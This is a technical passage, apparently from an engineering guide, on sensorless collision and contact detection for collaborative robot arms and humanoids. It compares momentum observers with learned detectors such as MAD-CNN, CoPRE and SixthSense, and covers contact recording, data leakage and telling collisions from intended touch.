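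The force on a trapped hand builds more slowly, at 750 newtons per second. Half a metre from the axis, this raises the torque by 375 Nm per second. At a gain of 100, the residual crosses 4 Nm after about 19 milliseconds and 8 Nm after about 31. Both times are well within the bench's 87-millisecond limit, so either threshold would work with a perfect model.

### What forces the threshold up

No model is perfect, and the residual includes every torque that the model leaves out or gets wrong.

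**Payload.** If the model omits a two-kilogram part held half a metre from a horizontal joint axis, the residual settles at 9.8 Nm with nobody near the arm, almost the same as for the push in the example. The load on the bench arm changes at every handover, so the model has to change with it. A joint torque sensor doesn't help, because the part's weight exerts a real torque on the joint.

Friction opposes motion, so it changes sign when a joint reverses. If a joint has 3 Nm of friction and the model switches the sign slightly too early or too late, the residual is briefly off by 6 Nm.

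When a joint is stationary, static friction can take any value up to a maximum, depending on how hard the motor is pushing. Dalla Libera and colleagues repeatedly stopped a UR10 arm in the same posture and found that the current in one motor settled at three different values. Their standard model, which used only joint motion, could not predict all three, and its error stayed high long enough to cause false alarms.

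Engineers usually set the threshold by running the arm without contact and choosing a value above the signal they record. A single peak in that recording can therefore determine the threshold for the whole shift, and recordings that cover a wider range of motion contain more such peaks.

*CoPRE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two standard methods that estimate the joint torques expected without contact, one based on physics and one on a neural network. A low-cost six-joint arm, the ARX L5, pushed stacks of books that began to slide at 1.5 to 5.5 newtons. The researchers set each method's threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms in contact-free recordings. When those recordings included varied motion with stops and reversals, both methods missed all 45 pushes.

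Raising the threshold delays detection of a hard contact by only a few milliseconds, but soft contacts go undetected. With a threshold of 8 Nm, a joint's residual crosses the threshold only if the force exceeds 16 N at half a metre from the joint's axis, or 80 N at 10 cm. Joints nearer the base may have a longer lever arm and so respond to a smaller force.

### The baseline to beat

The momentum observer with a fixed threshold is a complete contact detector with an easily understood rule. It reports a contact if the residual at any joint exceeds a threshold such as 8 Nm. An engineer can weigh the part to check the model, calculate the delay from the gain, and state in newtons which contacts the detector will miss. The detector can't tell a collision from a guiding push, but it is the benchmark for detecting that contact has occurred.

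A learned detector is less transparent. To justify its use, it should miss fewer contacts or report them sooner on the same arm and at the same false-alarm rate.

Learned methods don't always pass this test. Zhu and colleagues repeated their book-pushing experiment with the right arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid. The physics-based method detected 42.2% of the pushes, and the standard neural network detected 16.3%. The physics-based method was not a strong baseline, because it used standard parameters for the robot and an acceleration estimate smoothed with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. A well-tuned momentum observer might have done better.

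### Learning only the error

A hybrid method keeps the observer and trains a network to predict its errors. Lim, Kim and Park did this on a two-joint test rig in *Momentum Observer-Based Collision Detection Using LSTM for Model Uncertainty Learning* (2021). They moved the rig for 90 minutes without contact, so that the observer's output was entirely friction and model error. They then trained an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for earlier inputs, to predict that output from the last second of joint positions and velocities. In use, the detector subtracts the network's prediction from the observer's output and treats the rest as contact. Unlike a network that outputs a contact decision directly, this one can be trained without recorded collisions.

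The correction made up for a missing physics model. When Lim and colleagues set the robot's modelled mass to zero, the average error on the first joint rose only from 0.402 to 0.409 Nm. The contact signal crossed the threshold in all ten test collisions, but ten are far too few to establish the miss rate of 1 in 100 that the bench requires.

The network was less accurate near standstill, where its typical error on the first joint was 1.344 Nm, than when the joint was moving faster, where it was 0.418 Nm. Even for the moving joint, the researchers set the threshold at 4.62 Nm, eleven times the typical error, because it had to exceed the largest error. A learned correction can therefore greatly reduce the average error without making the threshold low.

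Lim and colleagues also compared their method's timing with that of a joint torque sensor in three collisions. Their method was 3 and 6 milliseconds slower in two and 1 millisecond faster in the third. But they had smoothed the sensor's signal with a filter as slow as their observer, which had a gain of 20, so these figures are differences between two delayed signals. The filter equation implies that a sudden 10 Nm contact would take about 31 milliseconds to cross their threshold.

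Dalla Libera and colleagues had already addressed the standstill problem in 2019. They gave their learned model of motor current extra inputs from the controller: how far each joint was from its commanded position and velocity, and the commanded current. In a test with four pushes on the first joint, two of them with the arm nearly still, the signal rose clearly only during the pushes.

A push also changes these extra inputs. Zhu and colleagues warn that a model whose inputs already reflect a contact may predict the contact's torque as if it were normal, which shrinks the residual. Their method, CoPRE, replaces the physics model of joint torque with a learned one but leaves the arm's three most recent state measurements out of that model's inputs. CoPRE also gives less weight to joints with noisy residuals.

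CoPRE detected 74.1% of the pushes on the ARX arm and 82.2% on the G1. It detected at least 90% of pushes against stacks that resisted with 3.5 newtons or more on the ARX and 5.5 newtons or more on the G1. This is a large gain in sensitivity, but false alarms are still far too frequent for the bench, which can tolerate one false collision alarm in 40 hours. In new contact-free runs of the pushing task, the G1 detector falsely signaled contact 1.37% of the time, or about 49 seconds per hour.

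*Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (Chen, Pan and Toker, October 2026) comes closer to the bench arm. Chen, Pan and Toker trained a small network to correct the force estimate at the hand of a seven-joint Franka arm. During training, a force sensor at the hand measured the correct values. The arm then wiped a bowl while a person pushed on its body.

A seven-joint arm can swing its elbow while its hand stays still, so a push on the body can change the joint velocities without moving the hand. When the network read all the joint velocities, such pushes disturbed its correction. Chen and colleagues therefore gave it only the part of the joint motion that moves the hand:

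| Method | Typical error | Typical error during the first push | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum observer alone | 7.51 N | 9.33 N | 12.25 N |
| With a network that reads all joint motion | 0.96 N | 2.02 N | 3.05 N |
| With a network that reads only hand-moving motion | 0.73 N | 0.80 N | 1.89 N |

A tenfold reduction in error doesn't show that the method would detect collisions well. The training data covered contact forces of only 0 to 4 newtons, while the clamping limit for a hand is 140 newtons. The results cover force error but not detection delay or missed contacts. With the observer's gain of 10, a sudden 10 Nm contact would take 51 milliseconds to cross a 4 Nm threshold. The method is also designed to exclude pushes on the arm's body from the force estimate, but a collision detector has to report them. An engineer could use the corrected estimate for the gripper and monitor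 the joint residuals separately for the rest of the arm.

Hybrids are also spreading to humanoids. *FORGE* (2026) adds a learned correction to a momentum observer for a humanoid's two arms, which have no wrist force sensors. It estimates slowly changing forces, such as those from carrying a load, so its results provide little evidence about how well it would handle impacts.

### Separating out the task's own force

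Even a perfect residual rises when the arm presses a part into the fixture, because that force is external too. *Sensorless Collision-Detection Method Exploiting Static Redundancy for Robustness to Manipulation Forces* (Okabe and Honda, 2026) presents a way to remove the effect of this force without training data.

The method uses the fact that a force at the tool in a given direction loads the joints in a fixed ratio, which depends only on the arm's posture. Suppose that in the current posture, pressing down loads the shoulder joint twice as much as the elbow, however hard the arm presses. Torques of 6 and 3 Nm would then fit the pattern. If the torques are instead 6 and 0 Nm, the closest match is 4.8 and 2.4 Nm, which leaves 1.2 and −2.4 Nm unexplained. The collision signal is the size of this remainder, about 2.7 Nm. When a seven-joint arm presses in one direction, a collision can show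 up in the six remaining independent combinations of joint torque.

Okabe and Honda tested the idea on a six-joint xArm 6, using motor current corrected for gravity and friction. Pressing the tool against a gauge with 42 newtons produced a signal of about 3.5 Nm. Pressing the base of the last link against the gauge with 45.5 newtons, to imitate a collision, produced about 9 Nm. But the signal also reached about 6 Nm when the arm touched nothing, which they attribute to errors in the gravity and friction corrections. They set the threshold 20% above that, at 7.2 Nm, so a collision much softer than the one they tested would go undetected. The arm moved at no more than 10 millimetres per second, which matches the insertion speed at the bench.

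The method also can't distinguish a collision from the task when both load the joints in the same ratio, and better friction data can't fix this. In a simulation of a two-joint arm, it detected a force with components of 1 and 1 newton on the second link, but missed one of 1 and 0.705 newtons at the same point.

At the bench, the method could detect the robot's forearm hitting someone while the arm presses a part into place. It would miss a hand caught directly between the part and the fixture, because the hand pushes back in the same direction as a tightly fitting part. Okabe and Honda advise combining the method with another detector, which is essential here for detecting a trapped hand.

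## Record contacts and train a detector

To train a detector, someone has to bring the arm into contact with things many times and record the signals and when each contact starts. The recordings also need long stretches of ordinary work so that the detector can learn what to ignore.

### Provoke contacts safely

The arm has no trained detector to protect anyone while these recordings are made. In *Robust Collision Detection for Robots with Variable Stiffness Actuation by Using MAD-CNN*, Niu, Saad Saoud and Hussain (2023) had a two-joint robot move between random points while an operator struck it with a hand-held tool. The robot did not react to the blows. In *MAD-CNN* (2023), a revised version of the paper, they report restricting the joint angles, with a safety margin, so that the robot could not hit the table or itself.

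Switching off the arm's reaction to contact keeps its braking out of the recordings. Otherwise, a network could learn to recognise the braking, which comes too late to protect anyone. But with the reaction off, only the arm's speed and force limits protect the operator. At the bench, 0.13 metres per second is a sensible maximum, since above that speed the example arm would exceed the limit for contact with a face.

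Trapped-hand recordings should use a dummy rather than a person, because at 0.25 metres per second the force on a pinned hand would peak at 265 newtons. The dummy should be as stiff as a hand, which ISO puts at 75 newtons per millimetre. With a dummy half as stiff, the force would rise half as fast, and the detector would learn a slower event than the real one.

In *SixthSense*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a walking humanoid bump into a mannequin. When the robot stood still, they pressed on it with a rod fitted with a force sensor, at 14 points on 12 of its links.

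The recorded contacts also need to vary. *Learning-Based Real-Time Detection of Robot Collisions Without Joint Torque Sensors* (2021) distinguishes hard collisions, which are sharp impacts, from soft ones, in which someone pulls, pushes or catches the arm. A detector trained only on taps with a stick may miss a slow squeeze.

### Mark the start of each contact

To measure detection delay, the engineer needs a separate record of when each contact started. Niu and colleagues used a tool with a limit switch, which outputs 1 when pressed and 0 otherwise. Such a switch has to travel a short distance before it closes. If it travels 1 millimetre, the label comes 4 milliseconds late at 0.25 metres per second, but 100 milliseconds late at the bench's insertion speed of 10 millimetres per second.

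If a label marks a contact as starting later than it did, the first readings of that contact count as "no contact" in the training data, so the network learns to classify early signs of contact as "no contact". In testing, a late label makes the detection delay look shorter than it was.

Other methods have their own timing errors:

- **Pressure glove.** Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots*, had people touch a Franka arm while wearing a glove whose signal reached the computer in under 0.6 milliseconds. The glove registers only what its own sensors touch, so it would miss a bump with an elbow.
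- **Separate force sensor.** Chen and colleagues logged theirs on a laptop and synchronised its clock with the humanoid's. Any remaining offset between the clocks shifts every label by the same amount.
- **Video.** They used video to label the walking and lying recordings. At 30 frames per second, a frame lasts 33 milliseconds, over a third of the time the bench allows for a trapped hand.
- **Known position of the object.** Zhu and colleagues counted a push as starting when the arm reached the calculated position of the books. At their slowest speed, 20 millimetres per second, a position error of 2 millimetres would shift the start by 100 milliseconds.

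Contacts can also be labeled from the robot's own signal, without extra hardware. *FACTR 2* (2026) does this with two thresholds. A contact begins when the sum of the absolute residuals over all joints rises above the higher threshold, and ends when it falls below the lower one. The gap between the thresholds keeps small fluctuations in the sum from repeatedly switching the label on and off.

Labeling contacts with a threshold is reasonable for the paper's purpose, teaching robots to imitate demonstrations, but it is circular for a safety detector. A contact too weak to cross the threshold is labeled "no contact", so the detector learns to ignore it, and a test against the same labels counts the missed contact as correct.

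### Cut, balance and train

The next step is to cut the recordings into windows. Niu and colleagues built each window from 11 readings spaced 10 milliseconds apart, which cover a tenth of a second. Each reading contains a torque and a velocity for each of two joints, so the network takes 44 numbers as input.

A window that spans the start of a contact contains readings from before and after it, so the engineer has to decide whether to label it as contact. If the label depends only on the latest reading, the network learns to respond to the first signs of contact. If most of the readings must be contact, a network using the 200-millisecond window from the earlier example learns to respond only after 100 milliseconds, which exceeds the 87-millisecond limit for a trapped hand.

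Contacts are also rare. Suppose an hour of recording contains 60 contacts of 0.3 seconds each. They fill 18 seconds, or 0.5% of the hour, so a detector that never reports a contact is right 99.5% of the time. A network can learn to do the same unless training gives more weight to the windows that contain contact.

One remedy is to train the network on those windows more often. *FACTR 2* weights each moment by whether the robot is moving freely, is within a second of touching something or is already in contact, and samples training examples with probability proportional to their weight. In the example hour, a weight of 199 for contact and 1 for everything else would make about half of the training examples contacts.

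Balancing the data this way makes the network overestimate the probability of contact in real use. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of contact and contact-free windows gives a window a 90% probability of contact, or odds of 9 to 1. In real use, contact-free windows outnumber contact windows by 199 to 1, so the odds become 9 to 199 and the probability about 4%. The engineer therefore has to set the alarm threshold using recordings that keep the natural proportions.

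Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to reduce a penalty. The usual penalty, *binary cross-entropy*, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer. A contact rated at 90% adds 0.11 to the penalty and one rated at 10% adds 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. Niu and colleagues went through their training data 30 times. Zhu and colleagues checked their network on separate validation recordings and stopped when ten passes in a row brought no improvement, which reduces the risk that the network memorises its training data.

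### Filter the output over time

A trained network's output tends to flicker, so most detectors smooth it. A *persistence filter* reports contact only if the network detects it continuously for a set time. Song and colleagues instead take a majority vote over three successive windows.

Neighbouring windows share most of their readings, so one odd movement can cause a run of errors that a short filter may not remove. If the network's errors were independent, a short filter would almost eliminate false alarms. At 200 decisions per second with 1 in 100 wrong, three wrong decisions in a row would then start less than once an hour.

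The filter also delays detection. Zhu and colleagues required three successive readings above the threshold, and readings came about 32 milliseconds apart on the ARX arm and 20 on the G1 humanoid. Waiting for the second and third readings therefore adds about 64 milliseconds on the ARX and 40 on the G1.

The CoPRE detector caught 82.2% of the pushes on the G1 within half a second, but only 57.0% within a quarter of a second and 20.7% within a tenth. The pushes were gentle, with a maximum force of 5.5 newtons. The force on a trapped hand would exceed that after about 7 milliseconds, so CoPRE would probably detect a trapped hand sooner than it detected the pushes. Even so, the confirmation step alone would take between half and three-quarters of the time available at the bench.

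### Keep test recordings separate

A test is informative only if its data are new to the detector. When they aren't, the fault is called *data leakage*, and the easiest way to cause it is to cut all the recordings into windows, shuffle them and set some aside for testing. The windows of Song and colleagues overlap by half, so each shares 14 of its 28 readings with the window before it and the other 14 with the one after. If an engineer shuffled such windows and kept a fifth for testing, about 96% of the test windows would have at least one neighbour in the training data, and the network could score well by memorising that neighbour.

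Splitting one person's data between the training and test sets also causes leakage, because each person strikes or grips in a characteristic way. If both sets contain windows from the same worker, the test measures how well the detector handles that worker rather than a new one. Each recording session also has its own conditions, such as a warm gearbox or a particular load. The engineer should therefore assign whole people and whole sessions to either training or testing. With six volunteers, for example, the engineer can train the detector on five and test it on the sixth, repeating this until each volunteer has been the test subject once.

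How much this matters depends on the detector. Song and colleagues first trained and tested their networks in one arm posture, then trained them in three postures and tested them in a fourth. The networks had to recognise whether a person was tapping, pushing or grabbing the arm:

| Input to the network | Same posture | New posture |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals | 92.4% | 71.2% |
| Spectrograms (signal strength by frequency over time) | 95.7% | 95.8% |

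The two inputs look almost equally good when tested in the training posture. Only a test in a new posture shows that the network given raw signals had learned something specific to the training posture.

Test data can leak into a detector through the choice of settings as well as through training. Zhu and colleagues kept separate recordings for training, for choosing the saved version of the network and for setting the alarm threshold, and used none of their contact trials for any of these. The choice of calibration recordings still greatly affected detection. When they set the thresholds using only contact-free repeats of the pushing movement, the standard neural network on the ARX arm detected every push against the heaviest stack. Adding one recording of varied motion raised its threshold to about two and a half times its previous value, and the network then detected nothing.

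### The main designs

*Collision Detection for Industrial Collaborative Robots* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2019) replaced the hand-tuned threshold of older detectors with CollisionNet, a deep network that learns both which signal features to use and when to report a collision. According to Song and colleagues, CollisionNet is a convolutional network whose inputs include a wide range of joint data, such as external torques and accelerations.

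A *one-dimensional convolutional network* slides small filters along the time axis. Each filter multiplies a few successive readings by learned weights and adds the results. A filter with weights −1, 0 and 1, for example, measures how much a signal has risen over two steps. It gives 0 for the steady readings 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and 2.8 for the rising readings 0.2, 1.5 and 3.0. The weights are learned in training, and later layers combine the outputs of many filters into a decision.

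CollisionNet detects only whether a collision has occurred. In *Collision Identification of Collaborative Robots Using a Deep Neural Network*, Kwon, Jin and Lee (2021) extended the idea to locating the collision, which they describe as far more difficult.

**One network per joint.** An alternative is to give each joint its own small network, which reads only that joint's signals, and combine the results at the end. This leaves fewer connections to learn, so it should need less data. Niu and colleagues compared their detector, which uses this design, with a version that fed all the joint signals into one network. The separate networks missed none of 516 collisions, while the single network missed 6, and they were about 2.6 milliseconds faster. But they raised 581 false alarms, compared with 448 for the single network.

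Per-joint learning may make a detector easier to reuse. *Continuous Wavelet Network for Efficient and Transferable Collision Detection in Collaborative Robots* (2025) presents a detector that engineers can move from one joint to another using only a small amount of contact-free data from the new joint.

**Anomaly detectors** learn what contact-free motion looks like and treat anything unusual as a contact. CoPRE is one, and so is the torque model in *FACTR 2*, which needs only ten minutes of contact-free motion and a minute of training. The engineer can train such a detector without recording any contacts, but still needs real contacts to test it.

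In *Collision Detection for Low-Cost Robot Manipulators Using Probabilistic Residual Torque Modeling*, Shao, Singh and colleagues built a particularly simple detector for a four-joint arm weighing 3.2 kg. The arm ran through a varied movement without contact while a computer recorded each joint's velocity and its residual from a momentum observer. For each joint, they then fitted a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of bell-shaped hills that is higher where pairs of velocity and residual are more common.

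In use, the detector looks up the height at the current pair and reports a collision if that height is too low on any joint. A residual of 2 newton-metres might be normal while a joint reverses but suspicious while it moves steadily, and a single fixed threshold can't distinguish the two cases. At the same detection rate, the method cut the false-positive rate by more than half compared with the conventional observer.

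However, an anomaly detector can react to events that are unusual but not dangerous, such as a snagged cable or an unfamiliar load, and its output doesn't indicate what kind of contact has occurred. If the supposedly contact-free training data includes contacts, the detector learns to treat them as normal and may miss similar contacts later. *FWBC-VLA* (2026) therefore excludes labelled periods of contact when training its model of free motion.

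These designs differ in what the engineer has to record:

| Design | Input | Output | Contacts needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CollisionNet | Signals from all joints | Collision or not | Yes |
| One network per joint | Each joint's own signals, combined at the end | Collision or not | Yes |
| Gaussian mixture | Velocity and residual of each joint | How usual the pair is | No |
| CoPRE | Earlier joint states, plus commands up to the present | Expected torque, from which it computes a contact score | No |

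### A small study with a perfect detection rate

The 2023 study by Niu and colleagues uses an unusual robot, but it covers the whole procedure and reports enough numbers to check. The robot has two joints, each with springs that it can engage or release to set one of four stiffness levels. After a collision, the robot switches to the softest level to cushion the contact.

Their detector, MAD-CNN, has one small convolutional network per joint. The filters in the first layer combine three readings 40 milliseconds apart instead of three neighbouring ones, so a few weights cover most of the window. An *attention* layer gives more weight to the parts of the signal that matter most for the decision.

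The researchers trained MAD-CNN on four minutes of data with collisions, all at the highest stiffness. They tested it at that level and two softer ones, on 30 minutes of motion with 516 collisions and 45 minutes without contact. They also trained two existing designs on the same four minutes: the one-dimensional convolutional network from *Learning-Based Real-Time Detection of Robot Collisions Without Joint Torque Sensors*, and MNN, a per-joint network in use on a commercial Doosan arm. They then repeated the test with a 15-millisecond persistence filter:

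| Detector | Missed, of 516 | Reported mean delay | False alarms in 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD-CNN | 0 | 12.1 ms | 581 |
| MAD-CNN, filtered | 0 | 12.8 ms | 32 |
| Convolutional network | 26 | 23.6 ms | 222 |
| Convolutional network, filtered | 51 | 24.0 ms | 3 |
| MNN | 275 | 52.9 ms | 796 |
| MNN, filtered | 465 | 31.8 ms | 29 |

MAD-CNN's detection rate is impressive, especially at stiffness levels absent from its training data. Zero misses in 516 blows supports a miss rate below the bench's limit of 1 in 100 for blows of this kind, though it doesn't prove a rate of zero. But MAD-CNN raises about 775 false alarms an hour without the filter and about 43 with it. The filtered rate is still some 1,700 times the bench's limit of one in 40 hours.

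A filter that waits for 15 milliseconds of continuous contact signals can't raise an alarm 12.8 milliseconds after contact begins, unless the network was already signalling contact beforehand. Niu and colleagues most likely measured the reported delay up to the network's first positive output, not up to the moment when the filter let the alarm through. If so, the robot could react only after about 28 milliseconds.

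The researchers' other results also suggest that the reported delay leaves out the filter's waiting time. With a 27-millisecond filter, the reported delay was still only about 12.7 milliseconds. The researchers treat this stability as a sign of robustness and contrast it with an earlier study of MNN, in which a 3-millisecond filter lengthened the delay by 20.5%. But one would expect an increase if that study counted the waiting time. A delay of 28 milliseconds would still meet the bench requirement, so the correction does not rule out the detector, but it matters to anyone who calculates a stopping distance from the published figure.

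MNN's average delay appears to fall from 52.9 to 31.8 milliseconds when the filter is on because the average includes only the collisions that the detector caught, and the filtered version caught just 51. A detector can look faster by missing the slow cases, so an average delay means little without the number of misses.

Niu and colleagues note that MNN needs at least an hour of collision data and two hours of free motion. In this comparison it had four minutes of data. The result is good evidence that MAD-CNN learns from less data, but it doesn't show which detector would be better after three hours of recording. An engineer who can record that much data has little reason to reject MNN based on this table.

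The researchers tried filters of up to 27 milliseconds on the test collisions and chose 15 milliseconds, the longest that missed none, so the filtered result is partly tuned to the test data. They describe a single operator with a single tool, so the training and test collisions may also have come from the same person, and collisions with a new worker's shoulder would be a harder test.

The 27-millisecond filter left only 2 false alarms, both when the robot was switching on, but it missed 6 collisions, slightly over 1 in 100. It may be the better setting for the bench, since a false alarm at start-up is easy to suppress, but only a new set of recordings could confirm this.

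Without attention, MAD-CNN missed 2 collisions instead of none, but raised 284 unfiltered false alarms instead of 581. That could be a good trade at a bench where people learn from false stops to restart the arm without looking.

### From two joints to a whole body

Detecting contact is harder on a humanoid than on an arm because a humanoid's base isn't bolted down, the robot often has no precise measurement of the forces on its feet, and someone can touch it almost anywhere. SixthSense, the detector that Chen and colleagues built for the Unitree G1, takes one second of data at a time as input, made up of 96 signals from the joints and a motion sensor, sampled 50 times per second. It estimates whether something is touching each link of the body, and with what force and torque.

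The researchers trained it on simulated episodes, each with one contact, in which the robot stood, walked, lay down or copied recorded movements. They generated 100,000 episodes and kept a tenth for testing. Simulation removes two of the problems with recording, since nobody gets hurt and the simulator gives the exact start time of each contact. It doesn't reproduce a real robot perfectly, so they adjusted the network with 24 recordings from a real G1 and tested it on 288 others. The robot stood still in all of these recordings, and the test used the same set of links.

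Different contacts can produce nearly the same joint signals, and SixthSense can represent that ambiguity. It turns random numbers into an estimate in 24 steps, so repeated runs on the same data can give different plausible answers. In 200 runs on one elbow contact, it placed the contact at the elbow 58% of the time, at the shoulder 37% and at the wrist 5%. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether such percentages match real frequencies, so a safety engineer shouldn't yet treat them as probabilities.

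On the real robot, SixthSense detected 86.7% of contacts with a false-positive rate of 0.66%. A version that gave a single direct answer detected 91.0%, but its false-positive rate was 8.05%. A different kind of generative network detected 80.0%, with a false-positive rate of 6.47%. The researchers chose that network's threshold using the test recordings, which should have improved its results, so if anything the comparison understates SixthSense's lead over it.

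SixthSense is too slow for the trapped-hand case. It produces a new estimate every 100 milliseconds and takes about 50 to compute it. Even if one reading were enough to reveal the contact, the estimate would arrive 50 to 150 milliseconds after contact and would meet the 87-millisecond limit only about four times in ten. It would also miss about one contact in eight. Its strength is that it covers the robot's whole body without touch-sensitive skin, which could help the robot respond to a tug on its arm.

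Results from one robot also transfer poorly to another. Zhu and colleagues tried several kinds of network inside CoPRE and kept the rest of the method the same. Three of them were a plain feed-forward network, a GRU (a network with a memory, similar to an LSTM) and a transformer, which weighs all the readings in its window against one another. False-alarm time is the share of varied contact-free motion during which the detector wrongly signalled contact:

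| Network | ARX: pushes detected | ARX: false-alarm time | G1: pushes detected | G1: false-alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 77.8% | 14.18% | 81.5% | 0.84% |
| GRU | 57.0% | 0.72% | 92.6% | 0.45% |
| Transformer | 74.1% | 3.32% | 82.2% | 0.86% |

The GRU was the best of the three designs on the G1 by both measures, but it detected the fewest pushes on the ARX. The researchers used the transformer on both robots for consistency. An engineer with only one arm to protect can do better by recording contacts on that arm and training several designs on them.

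## Tell collisions from intended touch and task events

CollisionNet, MAD-CNN and CoPRE can detect that an arm has touched something, but they cannot distinguish between kinds of contact. The clues to the kind of contact are how sharply the force rises, how long it lasts, which frequencies it contains and what the arm was doing at the time.

### Clues to the kind of contact

Accidental collisions tend to be short and sharp, while intended contacts build up more gradually and last longer. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *An Online Robot Collision Detection and Identification Scheme*, recorded both on a seven-joint KUKA arm. Collisions typically lasted less than 200 milliseconds and intended contacts about 400. In their example signals, the collision was strong between 10 and 20 hertz and the intended contact below 10 hertz.

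These clues can mislead at the bench. If the arm traps a hand while pressing at 10 millimetres per second, the force rises by 750 newtons per second, and at half that speed by 375. When a worker shoves the arm, building up to 40 newtons over a tenth of a second, the force rises by 400 newtons per second, so a slow clamp can look gentler than an intentional shove. A part snapping into its fixture produces a sharp but harmless burst.

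Context settles some of these cases. A burst during the last few millimetres of an insertion is probably a snap, but one in mid-air can't be. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used physics simulations to label contacts by context, then trained a classifier on signals from the humanoid Rollin' Justin to distinguish collisions from the contacts its tasks require.

### What each confusion costs

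At the bench, mistaking one event for another would have roughly these effects:

| What happened | Safe reaction | Read as a collision | Read as a guiding push | Read as the worker taking the part | Read as a seated part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Stop, then back off | – | Arm yields but doesn't back off, so a pinned hand may stay pinned | Gripper opens and the part may fall on the person | Arm stops pressing but may hold its position against the hand |
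| Guiding push | Yield and follow | Arm stops and the worker has to push again | – | Part falls while the worker is steering | Gripper releases a part that isn't in the fixture |
| Worker takes the part | Open the gripper | Arm stops, or backs off and drags the part from the worker's hands | Arm follows the hand but keeps hold of the part | – | Gripper may open before the grasp is firm |
| Part is seated | Stop pressing and release | Needless stop | Arm goes slack while still holding the part | Gripper opens, with little harm if the part has locked | – |

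A robot that correctly identifies a collision can still react unsafely. Zhang and colleagues' arm stopped and held its position until someone cleared the alarm, which would keep a trapped hand under pressure. In *Detection of Collaboration and Collision Events during Contact Task Execution*, Franzel, Eiband and Lee (2020) suggest a rebound in the direction that most relieves the contact and stress that the reaction must also handle clamping.

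An engineer can build unequal costs into the decision. Suppose that yielding to a collision is 50 times as bad as stopping for a guiding push. If the detector gives the push a probability *p*, yielding has the lower expected cost only when:

50 · (1 − *p*) < *p*

The arm should then yield only if *p* exceeds about 98%. A detector that simply picks the likelier kind would yield at 51%.

The task program can rule out other confusions. It can ignore "worker takes the part" unless the arm is holding a part out, and "part is seated" except near the fixture. In free motion, the detector then mainly has to tell a collision from a guiding push. During an insertion, the hard case is telling a trapped hand from a tight fit.

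### A soft hammer and a gloved hand

Zhang and colleagues studied how to tell a collision from an intended contact. Seven people touched a plastic ball on the tip of a robot arm while the arm moved between several positions. They struck the ball quickly with a soft hammer for collisions and pressed it with a gloved hand for intended contacts. A second experimenter noted the time and type of each contact.

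The arm recorded the external torque on each joint 1,000 times per second. The researchers cut 300-millisecond segments from these recordings: 6,718 of collisions, 7,346 of intended contacts and 13,633 without contact.

The two kinds of contact differed in the object used as well as in the intention. A classifier could learn to distinguish a hammer from a glove and still fail when the arm runs into a stationary shoulder. All the contacts were also at the tip, so the results provide little evidence about a blow to the forearm.

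For each joint, the researchers calculated 18 features of the torque signal, or 126 in all. One compares the signal's energy (the sum of its squared values) in the two halves of the window:

energy increase = ½ · log₁₀(energy in second half / energy in first half)

The result is −1 for a knock that puts 100 times as much energy into the first half as into the second, and +0.5 for a growing push that puts ten times as much into the second half as into the first. Another feature applies the same formula to the energy above and below 10 hertz. Other features include the average torque, the largest deviation from that average, and the strongest frequency.

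Many features carried nearly the same information, so the researchers dropped some of the correlated ones. They also used the ReliefF algorithm, which favours features whose values differ between similar examples of different classes but match between examples of the same class. This left 12 features for each of joints 1, 2 and 4, or 36 in total.

They compared four classifiers by training each on nine-tenths of the training data and scoring it on the rest, ten times over:

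| Classifier | How it decides | All 126 features | 36 chosen features | 12 features from one joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Straight boundaries based on the average and spread of each kind | 94.8% | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | Vote among the five most similar recordings | 97.5% | 96.3% | 88.0% |
| Support vector machine | Boundaries with the widest possible margin | 97.3% | 96.0% | 86.4% |
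| Neural network | 48 units in one hidden layer | 96.8% | 96.6% | 89.7% |

The researchers chose the neural network, but the choice of features mattered more than which of the top three classifiers they used. With all 36 features, those three scored within 0.6 percentage points of one another, even though the support vector machine used only linear boundaries. Using features from only one joint lowered each score by at least 6.9 points.

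On the quarter of the samples held back for testing, the network was right 96.5% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the samples before splitting them, so the same people probably appeared in both training and testing. The errors were mostly missed contacts:

| True kind | Read as collision | Read as intended contact | Read as no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision (1,665) | 95.6% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
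| Intended contact (1,861) | 0.5% | 93.7% | 5.8% |
| No contact (3,399) | 0.4% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

The network assigned the wrong type to only 24 of the 3,526 contacts and missed 168. But each of these test windows began when the contact did, so the network had 300 milliseconds of contact to classify, far longer than the 80-millisecond limit for a collision at the bench.

### Five votes on nearly the same data

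In live use, a window at first contains mostly readings from before the contact, which makes early predictions less accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that single predictions were at most 77.3% accurate within 50 milliseconds of the start of contact and passed 93% only after 200 milliseconds.

Even the 77.3% figure overstates the network's performance, because half the test windows contained no contact and were easy to classify. At 50 milliseconds, the network recognised 72.5% of the collisions but only 31.9% of the intended contacts.

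To get a reliable answer sooner, the researchers combined five successive predictions, *r*₁ to *r*₅, using Bayes' rule. For each kind of contact, the rule multiplies how common that kind is by how often the network makes each of those predictions when that kind is present:

P(kind | *r*₁…*r*₅) ∝ P(kind) · P(*r*₁ | kind) · … · P(*r*₅ | kind)

Dividing each result by the sum over all three kinds turns them into probabilities. For speed, the live program replaces this calculation with a simple count:

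1. If at least four of the five predictions are "collision", report a collision.
2. Otherwise, if at least two are "intended contact", report an intended contact.
3. Otherwise, report no contact.

When the evidence is mixed, the vote count favours the wrong outcome. The arm yields if three votes are for "collision" and two for "intended contact", and the system reports nothing if three are for "collision" and two for "no contact". Given the consequences of errors at the bench, an engineer would want the arm to stop in both cases.

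Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the prediction errors are independent for a given kind of contact. Here they are far from independent, because the five windows start 1 millisecond apart and all share 296 of their 300 readings. If the network misclassifies one window, it will probably misclassify all five.

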